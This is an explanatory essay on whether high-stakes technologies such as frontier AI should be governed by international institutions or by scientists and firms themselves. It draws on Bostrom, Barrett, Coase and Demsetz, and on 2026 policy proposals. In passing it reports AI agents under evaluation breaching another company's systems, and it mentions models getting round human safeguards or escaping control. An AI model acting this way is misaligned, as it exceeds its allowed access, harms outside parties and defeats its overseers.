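# International or community governance for high-stakes technologies: does the size of the harm decide, or what works?

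## What the choice is between

Some technologies can harm people who live far from where the technology is built or used. A laboratory that makes a virus more contagious puts people at risk without their agreement, and so does a company that trains an AI system able to break into computers. Governments, scientists and companies have argued since the 1940s about who should set the limits on such work, first over nuclear energy, later over chemicals and biology, and now over artificial intelligence. The answers range from treaties and international agencies to rules that scientists and companies make for themselves.

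In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could cross national borders, which would make one company's safety practice a security concern for other countries.

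Two very different proposals followed that autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General asked member states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

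### The basic terms

A **transformative technology** is one that changes society in a way nobody can practically undo. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) counts a change as practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. The paper distinguishes three levels of transformation. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but little else, electricity spread through the whole economy, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed human life altogether. A technology can be transformative without being dangerous, as electricity shows. A high-stakes technology is a transformative one that could also do harm on a scale no company or country could repair. Many people now put **frontier AI**, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, in that class.

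An **externality** is harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. For example, a factory saves money by venting smoke, and its neighbours pay the medical bills. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, describes economists' usual remedies. A government can tax the polluter by the amount of the damage, or the parties can bargain if property rights are clear, negotiation is cheap and nobody hides relevant information. Both remedies work less well when the damage is global, as with greenhouse gases, because there are few ways to make emitters pay. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, see the same problem in AI. People anywhere can misuse a system built in one country, so a state's regulation may fail to protect even its own citizens.

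**Free riding** means benefiting from others' restraint without holding back oneself. If every AI company but one delays a risky model, that company benefits from the added safety and also gets the customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning. Suppose that my benefit depends mostly on what others do, that I lose more by contributing than my contribution returns to me, and that my choice barely affects theirs. Then I do better by going ahead whatever the others do, because I benefit anyway if they hold back and my restraint is wasted if they don't. When everyone reasons like this, everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. Cooperation is harder in large groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his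 part, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse.

Thomas Hobbes's answer was to use penalties to make breaking the rules less attractive. A **sanction** is a penalty for a member that breaks the rules, such as a fine, a forced shutdown or expulsion from a trade association.

**Verification** means outsiders checking that a party does what it promised. For example, an inspector might rerun part of an AI training run to see whether it matches what the company declared. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three purposes of verification, which are to detect breaches, deter them and build confidence among the parties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates an international AI agreement into the rules, the institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical means of checking and enforcing. An agreement can have either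 checking or penalties without the other, as when inspectors find a breach but nobody has the power to act on it.

A **choke point** is a scarce input through which someone can control a technology, such as enriched uranium, the classic example, or, more recently, advanced chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated supply is at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. High-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, scores 4,174. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one Dutch company, ASML, makes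 them all. For comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control.

### What international institutions can do

An **international institution** is a body or treaty that states create to set rules, share knowledge, inspect or enforce across borders. The Institute for Law & AI's review, *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models and collected the objections to each.

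| Model | What such a body does | Existing example | A doubt about using it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts agree on, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Researchers disagree about the risks and lack access to company data |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum in which to agree on a response and issue informal standards | OECD, G20 | A broad membership may agree only on very little |
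| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states to carry them out | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspects, licenses, tracks materials, restricts exports or bans | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States may never agree to such close oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Looks for weak points, gives early warning and coordinates the reply | Financial Stability Board | Help may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
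| International joint research | Pools money, equipment and scientists | CERN, the European physics laboratory | It may draw safety researchers away from the companies building AI |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Shares a technology with those who lack it, sometimes on conditions | The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | It may spread dangerous capabilities |

A call to put a technology "under international institutions" can mean almost anything from a panel that writes reports to an inspectorate that can demand entry. Compulsion belongs mainly to the enforcement model, but other models can include it. Some coordinating bodies require states to adopt detailed rules. Robert Trager and others, whose plan the review describes, would have an international body certify national AI regulators and let states raise trade barriers as sanctions against countries that fail. Joint research can also become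 coercive if no other project is allowed, as in the 1946 American plan to give an international authority a monopoly over atomic energy.

On AI, states have so far made the most progress in building scientific consensus. The UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays a possible problem with the whole model, which is that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Guterres's November request goes beyond expert reports. He wants independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which are matters of coordination and emergency response.

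Norm-setting bodies mostly produce **soft law**, meaning standards and pledges that set expectations but that courts won't enforce. The OECD's principles on AI are an example. Much soft law comes from scientists and firms rather than states.

The review classifies the seven models but does not rank them. It leaves the question of how well each would reduce risk to further research, and notes that treaties in general have an imperfect record of achieving their stated purposes.

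### What practitioners can do for themselves

In **community governance**, the practitioners of a science or technology make and uphold their own rules without the state compelling them to. This is called **industry self-governance** when the practitioners are firms acting through codes, associations, audits or joint commitments.

Biology has the most examples, many of them in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the record of a workshop on research that could be used for harm as well as good. Professional norms are the most familiar form. The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes widely accepted guidelines for scientists in the field, and the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set conditions for their own experiments. Such norms can be quite specific. iGEM, a competition in which some 6,000 students engineer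 organisms each year, discovered that one team had come close to making a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a population. None of the parts was on a control list, so the project had not been flagged. iGEM now forbids gene drives unless its safety committee gives permission.

Publication rules apply at the end of the research. In 2003 a group of leading journals endorsed reviewing manuscripts for dangerous content, and some journals use checklists and specialist advisers. Two speakers at the workshop doubted that this is the right stage to catch a problem, because the experiment is already over. Preprints, which researchers post online before any review, weaken the check further.

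Funders and patent holders also make rules. Britain's three largest funders of life-science research, two government agencies and a private foundation, make applicants consider how others might misuse the work. Holders of stem-cell patents could state in every licence whether the licensee may use the technique for cloning. Community governance does have sanctions here, since an editor can reject a paper, a funder can refuse a grant, and a patent holder can go to court. Going to court relies on state power, so the boundary of community governance is less clear than the definition suggests.

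Trade-association codes bind the firms that join. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members make custom DNA, has a common protocol for screening customers and the sequences they order. Firms outside an association don't have to follow its code, and they are usually the free riders.

Joint company pledges are looser. The accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to keep the controls working, an independent outside assessor, and a board committee to see that the company fixes the problems they find. Trump called it "morally binding". The text lists no penalty for a breach, as China's state television news service, 央视新闻, reported in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), citing American media. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,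 a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward a self-regulation standard but found that it left other questions open. The accord is industry self-governance with some government involvement, since Trump brokered and signed it and its text allows that legislators might later turn the steps into law.

Open-source communities, which publish software for anyone to copy and change, have their own rules. Maintainers decide which changes enter the official version, licences may forbid certain uses, and hosting sites may remove a file. None of these measures removes copies that people have already downloaded.

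### National law in between

National law can compel compliance, which community governance cannot, but its formal authority mostly stops at the border. Many international promises also take effect through national law. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, requires its members to pass domestic laws and has no formal mechanism of its own for checking whether they comply.

A national or regional rule can influence companies well beyond its borders when it governs a large market. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above a computing threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations). A company based elsewhere that wants European customers has to take those duties into account. Export controls affect other countries more directly. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands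 restrict sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and they didn't need a worldwide treaty to do so.

The state also often relies on practitioners. Participants in the National Academies' workshop heard that American policy on dangerous biology covers 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and that the scientist in charge must first notice that a project qualifies. The biosafety official who described how this works at the University of Chicago said that some researchers answer "no" to every screening question because they do not understand what they are working with. Regulators who depend on an industry's knowledge also risk **regulatory capture**, in which firms come to steer the regulator that should oversee them, for example by drafting its safety tests.

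### Three questions that people run together

People arguing over whether international bodies or communities should govern high-stakes technologies tend to switch between asking how bad the harm could be, who can prevent it, and who has the right to decide.

How bad the harm could be is a question about the technology and the world, and an honest estimate may be a wide range. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach neither predicts a severe loss of human control over AI nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that control will last.

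The question of who can prevent the harm is about **efficacy**, meaning how much an arrangement lowers the expected harm in practice, given the chance that it is set up and obeyed. For example, a hypothetical treaty that would remove 90% of a danger, but has only a 10% chance of coming into force and holding, removes 9% in expectation. A company code that would remove 30%, with an 80% chance of holding, removes 24%. If the treaty's chance were 50%, it would remove 45%, so the comparison depends heavily on estimates that are hard to make.

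Who has the right to decide is a moral and political question, and even people who favour a bigger role for the wider world answer it differently. Guterres said at a summit in November that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). At the same summit the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A country's freedom to build AI on its own terms can conflict with other countries' say over what it builds.

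The answers can also point to different bodies. ASML and the Dutch government could do more than almost anyone to slow the spread of advanced chips, but the rest of the world never chose them to do so. The UN General Assembly has a far better claim to speak for the people at risk, but it controls no chip factories. The size of the danger alone is not enough to determine which of them should act.

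### Four positions

- The **magnitude argument** holds that the size of a possible harm is itself the reason to place a technology under international institutions.
- The efficacy view holds that the choice should go to whichever arrangement reduces the danger most in practice, whoever runs it.
- The self-governance view holds that scientists and firms should set most of the limits, because they understand the technology best and can change their rules faster than states can.
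- The combined view favours **polycentric governance**, in which many partly independent centres of decision at different levels, among them courts, insurers, professional bodies and national regulators, each do part of the work.

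## The case that the size of the harm calls for international institutions

People who want AI under international control usually begin with how bad the harm could be. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, argue for such control in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026). An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Robinson and Üzümcü point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, write that "we have governed global risks before", and want the world to do the same for AI.

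In the same week, two international lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026), wrote in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that tech leaders' warnings about their own technology "demand urgent international legal efforts". Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) quotes Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, as sharing these insiders' concerns. A week later, according to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to stop advanced models from getting round human safeguards.

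After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Mary Robinson noted that the commitments made there were still voluntary and asked for an international AI safety body (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). She and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed *Governments must act now*, a declaration by The Elders, a group of former leaders. The declaration gives the United Nations "an essential role".

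The magnitude argument depends on reasons why a large danger would call for an international body, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known ones.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to careful policy.

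Nick Bostrom's main illustration in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" changes one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. If a government had closed its physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. Once the method was out, extortionists, fanatics and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, even though the scientists and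 governments in this story are no more reckless than the real ones were.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the **semi-anarchic default condition**. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

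- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when national security is at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

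He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes": bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective preventive policing, in every country |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
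| Type-2b | Many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, with penalties for polluters after the fact |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, provided less cautious actors don't follow |

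Bostrom reaches his conclusion by elimination. Stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself, while slowing selected technologies mostly buys time. Changing people's motives doesn't help enough either. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because for many conceivable weapons the remaining half would be plenty. He also has little faith in scientists' silence. Szilard did persuade some physicists not to publish on fission, but others refused, and a later debate over whether to publish avian flu research drew more attention to it. (Bostrom concedes that a really successful suppression might leave no public record.)

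The remaining options are policing and global governance, and each addresses a threat that the other does not. A state with perfect control of its own citizens can still launch a first strike, and a treaty among states does little about a lone attacker if the states cannot find him. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its laboratories, and global governance would be needed to make reluctant states do so.

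The extreme policing Nick Bostrom has in mind is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the feed, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He uses "global governance" to mean the ability to resolve disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved, and it need not extend to trade or anything else.

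### When one defector undoes everyone's restraint

Bostrom's pathogen example shows why the number of cooperating countries can be a poor guide to safety. Economists explain this more generally using the idea of a **global public good**, which benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. An intact ozone layer is one example. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett classified these goods by how countries' contributions combine.

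For a *summation* good, contributions add up. If ten countries emit equal amounts of a greenhouse gas and nine of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 45%, even though the tenth is free riding. For a *best-shot* good, the largest single effort is enough. Researchers in the United States developed both polio vaccines with money from a private charity, the March of Dimes, and people now use them around the world. For a *weakest-link* good, the supply depends on whoever contributes least. If nine of ten countries eliminate smallpox and the tenth doesn't, the world has not eradicated smallpox, and the nine must keep vaccinating.

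The eradication of smallpox is the great success among weakest-link problems. The disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Eradication cost about $100 million more over roughly ten years than continued control would have, and it saved about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1. Yet the programme nearly failed, and governments gave very little beyond their compulsory contributions to the World Health Organization.

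Limits on dangerous technology mostly ask countries to refrain from something. Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* treats mutual restraint as a separate class of problem, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. Restraint is a weakest-link problem when one violation is enough for disaster. Barrett's example is defence against bioterrorism. A pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone, so 192 careful governments cannot protect themselves from carelessness in the 193rd. Because each government receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention, Barrett expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

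If a single violator could cause the whole harm, there is a strong reason to want some way of influencing the least careful country. This reason is weaker if harm grows in proportion to the number of violators, as with gases that damage the ozone layer, because one violator then does limited damage. AI may belong in either group. A worldwide increase in AI-written fraud would be the sum of many small harms, while a system that permanently escaped human control would need to escape only once.

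### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning actor can be the weakest link. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which everybody wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. Each member estimates whether some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, would do more good than harm. The estimates contain honest errors, and the member with the most optimistic estimate acts. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the idea through a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

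Suppose a step is harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of mistaking it for beneficial and so taking it. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Independent actors | Chance that someone acts, if each errs 1% of the time | Chance that someone acts, if each errs 15.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16% |
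| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 20 | 18% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% |

The 15.9% comes from the paper's example, in which the step has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The calculation assumes the errors are independent. The total would rise more slowly with each added actor if actors read the same reports and made the same mistakes.

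Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge that decision. They are more critical of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859, when many others could have done so but hadn't.

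National law often only moves the problem from individuals to governments. If twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, and nineteen governments decided against it, the twentieth could still go ahead and change the climate for everyone. This is how the unilateralist's curse supports the case for international institutions. But the paper proposes a broader remedy, which is that people in such situations should defer to the group. It counts the scientists' moratorium before Asilomar and the journals' screening of risky papers as ways of doing so, although no state imposed either.

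International bodies can also suffer from the curse in reverse. When every member has to agree, the most pessimistic member can block a good proposal. This can happen with treaties that every signatory must ratify, and in the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. If each of the five had a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging a good resolution harmful, at least one would block it 58% of the time. A majority vote avoids both problems because the middle opinion decides, but states rarely accept majority votes on their own security.

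Critics have objected that the unilateralist's curse affects only people who reason badly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal accounts fail to mention that the agents in the model are irrational. A rational agent would notice that its decision matters only when everybody else has declined to act, and would take their reluctance as evidence against acting. Bostrom and colleagues had already worked this out. In one version of their model, where the break-even estimate is zero, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents and above 1 if there are four. They doubt that real people can make this adjustment, because people fall well short of ideal reasoning and can seldom put a precise number on the value of a real decision.

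*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the opposite objection, that acting alone usually turns out well. The 2016 paper acknowledges that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among his colleagues. It replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so heavily that a little more of it did good. Science, by contrast, now rewards whoever is first. In any case, a good average record offers little reassurance about a step whose worst outcome would be irreversible.

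### What a firm cannot pay for

For ordinary harms, the law can let a company decide for itself and make it pay for any damage, which gives it a reason to be careful. This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A firm worth $50 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay at most 1% of it, because its shareholders can lose only what they invested, and even a firm worth ten times as much could pay only 10%.

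Suppose the firm's project has a one in a thousand chance of causing that $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $50 million. A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion, but the firm's expected loss by only $25 million. A firm that considered only its own finances would not buy it, even if the courts worked perfectly and every victim could sue. Compulsory insurance raises the amount victims can recover, but only as far as the insurers' capital allows, and nobody would be left to sue if the disaster killed everyone.

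Bostrom suggests in a footnote that when someone takes a risk for private profit or prestige and the whole world bears it, appeals for voluntary caution may achieve little, and the solution may require stronger global governance. The liability problem alone shows only that somebody has to set rules before the harm happens, which a national regulator could do by refusing a licence or demanding the $200 million precaution. The case for international institutions arises when most of the victims live abroad, so that the regulator's own voters gain little from strict rules, or when the firm can move to a country with laxer ones.

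### No second attempt

Aviation became safer largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules. That method works only if people survive one accident and can prevent the next. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will lead to everyone's death at about 50%. Other experts would give very different numbers, but even at much lower odds, regulators could not rely on learning from accidents, because one might leave no survivors.

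The early history of nuclear weapons includes a close call of this kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the scientists made their mistake in calculating the bomb's yield rather than the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

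He then supposes that the calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would surely have liked to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany might not wait. Competition can make careful people risk everyone's lives even when they know the odds. Only an arrangement that also binds their rivals removes that pressure.

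Irreversibility also affects when governments should act. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Bostrom is similarly impatient because an agreement takes years to negotiate and a few holdouts can delay it for decades, while the time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection from it could be days. But people do learn from smaller incidents. The breach of Hugging Face's systems did no irreversible damage and gave the UN panel something concrete to study. The argument for acting in advance is strongest where a technology gives no such warnings. However, a world authority that went badly wrong might also be hard to undo.

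### From a vast harm to a particular institution

These mechanisms explain how ordinary safeguards fail when the stakes are high enough, but they don't yet show that a given institution is the solution. Algebra helps to separate the two claims.

If arrangement A lowers the probability of a harm of size H by a and costs C₁, and arrangement B lowers it by b and costs C₂, then A is the better choice when (a − b) × H is greater than C₁ − C₂. For example, an international inspectorate might cost $20 billion and lower the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points, while an industry code might cost $1 billion and lower it by 0.2 points. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the inspectorate's extra protection is worth $1 billion, which doesn't justify spending another $19 billion. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the extra protection is worth $100 billion, and the inspectorate is the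 better choice.

Those who emphasize the size of the harm are right that it can justify measures that would otherwise look absurdly expensive. But a larger harm multiplies whatever difference in protection already exists between institutions, so it also makes choosing an ineffective one worse, even if that institution is international. If the inspectorate lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, a bigger disaster would strengthen the case for the code instead.

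Some of the largest threats don't require a new international institution. A review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* mentions a missile system for diverting an asteroid on course for a catastrophic impact. Everybody on Earth would benefit, yet one country could build the system alone and still gain more than it spent. Coordination would still help, because each capable government would prefer that another one paid.

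In RFF's *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett writes that without a world government, countries must usually cooperate to supply global public goods, and he lists smallpox and the ozone layer among the successes. But in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, he warns that there are no off-the-shelf cures and that the remedy has to suit the problem. He sees no reason to presume that the world would be better off if states gave up their sovereignty. He also thinks a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link problems, because solving them requires every country to take part and countries are free to stay out of treaties.

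Penalties don't easily solve this, because a punishment deters defectors only if it is severe and the other members are willing to carry it out. Severe punishments tend to hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat less believable, particularly in large groups. Barrett compares the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and, after 1990, paid developing countries' extra costs of compliance. The Kyoto Protocol did too little to make countries join or comply. Both dealt with worldwide harm, but their results differed, in good part because of the incentives they created and how hard each problem was.

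Bostrom's argument leaves the choice of institution open too. He wants a capacity to prevent devastation, and he says that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice. Robinson, Üzümcü and The Elders plainly want something different. To get from Bostrom's conclusion to the United Nations, they need a further premise about who has the right to decide.

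### Criticism of Bostrom, and the replies

Much of the published criticism concerns surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that some possible inventions are what Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that bring disaster by default, but criticises his proposed response. One reader replied that the essay didn't really disagree with Bostrom, because stopping people from using such a technology calls for something like mass surveillance. The essay's author answered by quoting Bostrom's summary, where he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone had invented them. The author read this as explicit advocacy of such surveillance.

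Bostrom calls his reasons for stronger policing and global governance *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations could outweigh them, and he declines to judge the overall balance. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. It is therefore too strong to say that he advocates these measures. But the paper is more than a thought experiment, because he tells readers who can influence these matters that fundamental changes may be the only general protection.

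Another objection is that it is pointless to recommend leaving the semi-anarchic condition when nobody has shown how the world could do so. Bostrom proposes starting with partial measures. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, stricter customer checks by biotech suppliers, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of machines that anyone can buy. Funders and ethics committees could also look harder at how others might misuse a line of research. These steps are far more achievable than a world authority, and scientists and companies could take several of them without a treaty. He warns that they would cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

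The Cold War poses a problem for both sides of this dispute. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they and other countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom takes this as a warning against relying on states to improvise an agreement once a new danger appears. But it is equally a reason to doubt his remedy, since the same governments that could not agree to remove the most obvious threat to their survival would have to build the stronger institutions he has in mind. He considers the reply that a greater danger would have produced a greater will to cooperate, and calls it "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

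## The case that effectiveness should decide

Someone who holds the efficacy view can accept everything Nick Bostrom writes about how bad a technology might be, and still dispute that the severity of the danger determines which institution should govern it. An inspectorate that governments never set up protects nobody, and one they set up and then ignore does little better. The reasoning behind this view comes from economists and lawyers who were arguing about straying cattle, factory smoke and property rights.

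### Comparing real institutions with each other

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that making a factory pay damages, pay a tax or move because its smoke harms its neighbours often leads to undesirable results. Most economists in the 1950s favoured these remedies. Coase's best-known example is a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Three steers destroy $6 worth of crops a year, four destroy $10 worth, and a fence costs $9 a year. The fence is worth building for four steers but not for three, although the crops suffer in both cases.

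Institutions also take time and money to run. People who want to settle a dispute privately must find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A government can avoid these steps by issuing an order and having the police enforce it, but its officials make mistakes, face political pressure and have no competitor to keep them efficient. Coase concluded that a market failure does not prove regulation would do better, and that doing nothing is sometimes best.

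He did think regulation especially likely to help when the harm affects many people, because private bargaining is then costly. This supports public control of technologies that could hurt everyone, but it gives less support to international control, because bargaining among some 190 governments is also costly.

Harold Demsetz, another economist, named the underlying mistake in a 1969 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (2021). He called it the **nirvana approach**, and economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. People who take this approach compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and conclude that the existing one is inefficient because it falls short. In the **comparative institution approach**, they would ask which of the available arrangements comes closest to the ideal. Demsetz was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had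 shown how a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Arrow then assumed that government intervention would improve matters. Demsetz conceded that ideal intervention might, but objected that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged people to assume that the untried option is better, to forget what it costs, and to rely on everyone behaving unusually well. The last error, which he called "the people could be different fallacy", is easy to find in debates about dangerous technology. People who propose a treaty may assume that the great powers will let foreign inspectors into their military laboratories, and people who propose an industry code may assume that a company will shelve a profitable product while its rival sells one.

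Demsetz made this mistake himself. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) points to a 1967 article in which Demsetz explained why societies turn common property into private property. The article dwells on how hard it is for a whole community to agree on rules for what it shares, but does not estimate what it would cost to divide the property up. Critics of treaties can make the same mistake if they list everything that might go wrong with an international agency and then recommend self-governance without examining it as closely.

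The legal scholar Neil Komesar turned these ideas into a general method called **comparative institutional analysis**. In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), he argues that choosing which institution should pursue a goal matters as much as choosing the goal. Cole traces the method to a remark by Coase in 1964 that people are choosing between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". The sensible aim is then to find the one that will fail least. Otherwise, Cole warns, people call for government when the market fails, then for the market again when government fails.

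Komesar also observed that institutions tend to "fail together", often for the same reasons. If only a few engineers understand how an AI system could go wrong, for instance, customers can't judge the product and legislators can't write a good law about it. An international inspectorate would have the same trouble, and so would an industry association whose members kept secrets from one another.

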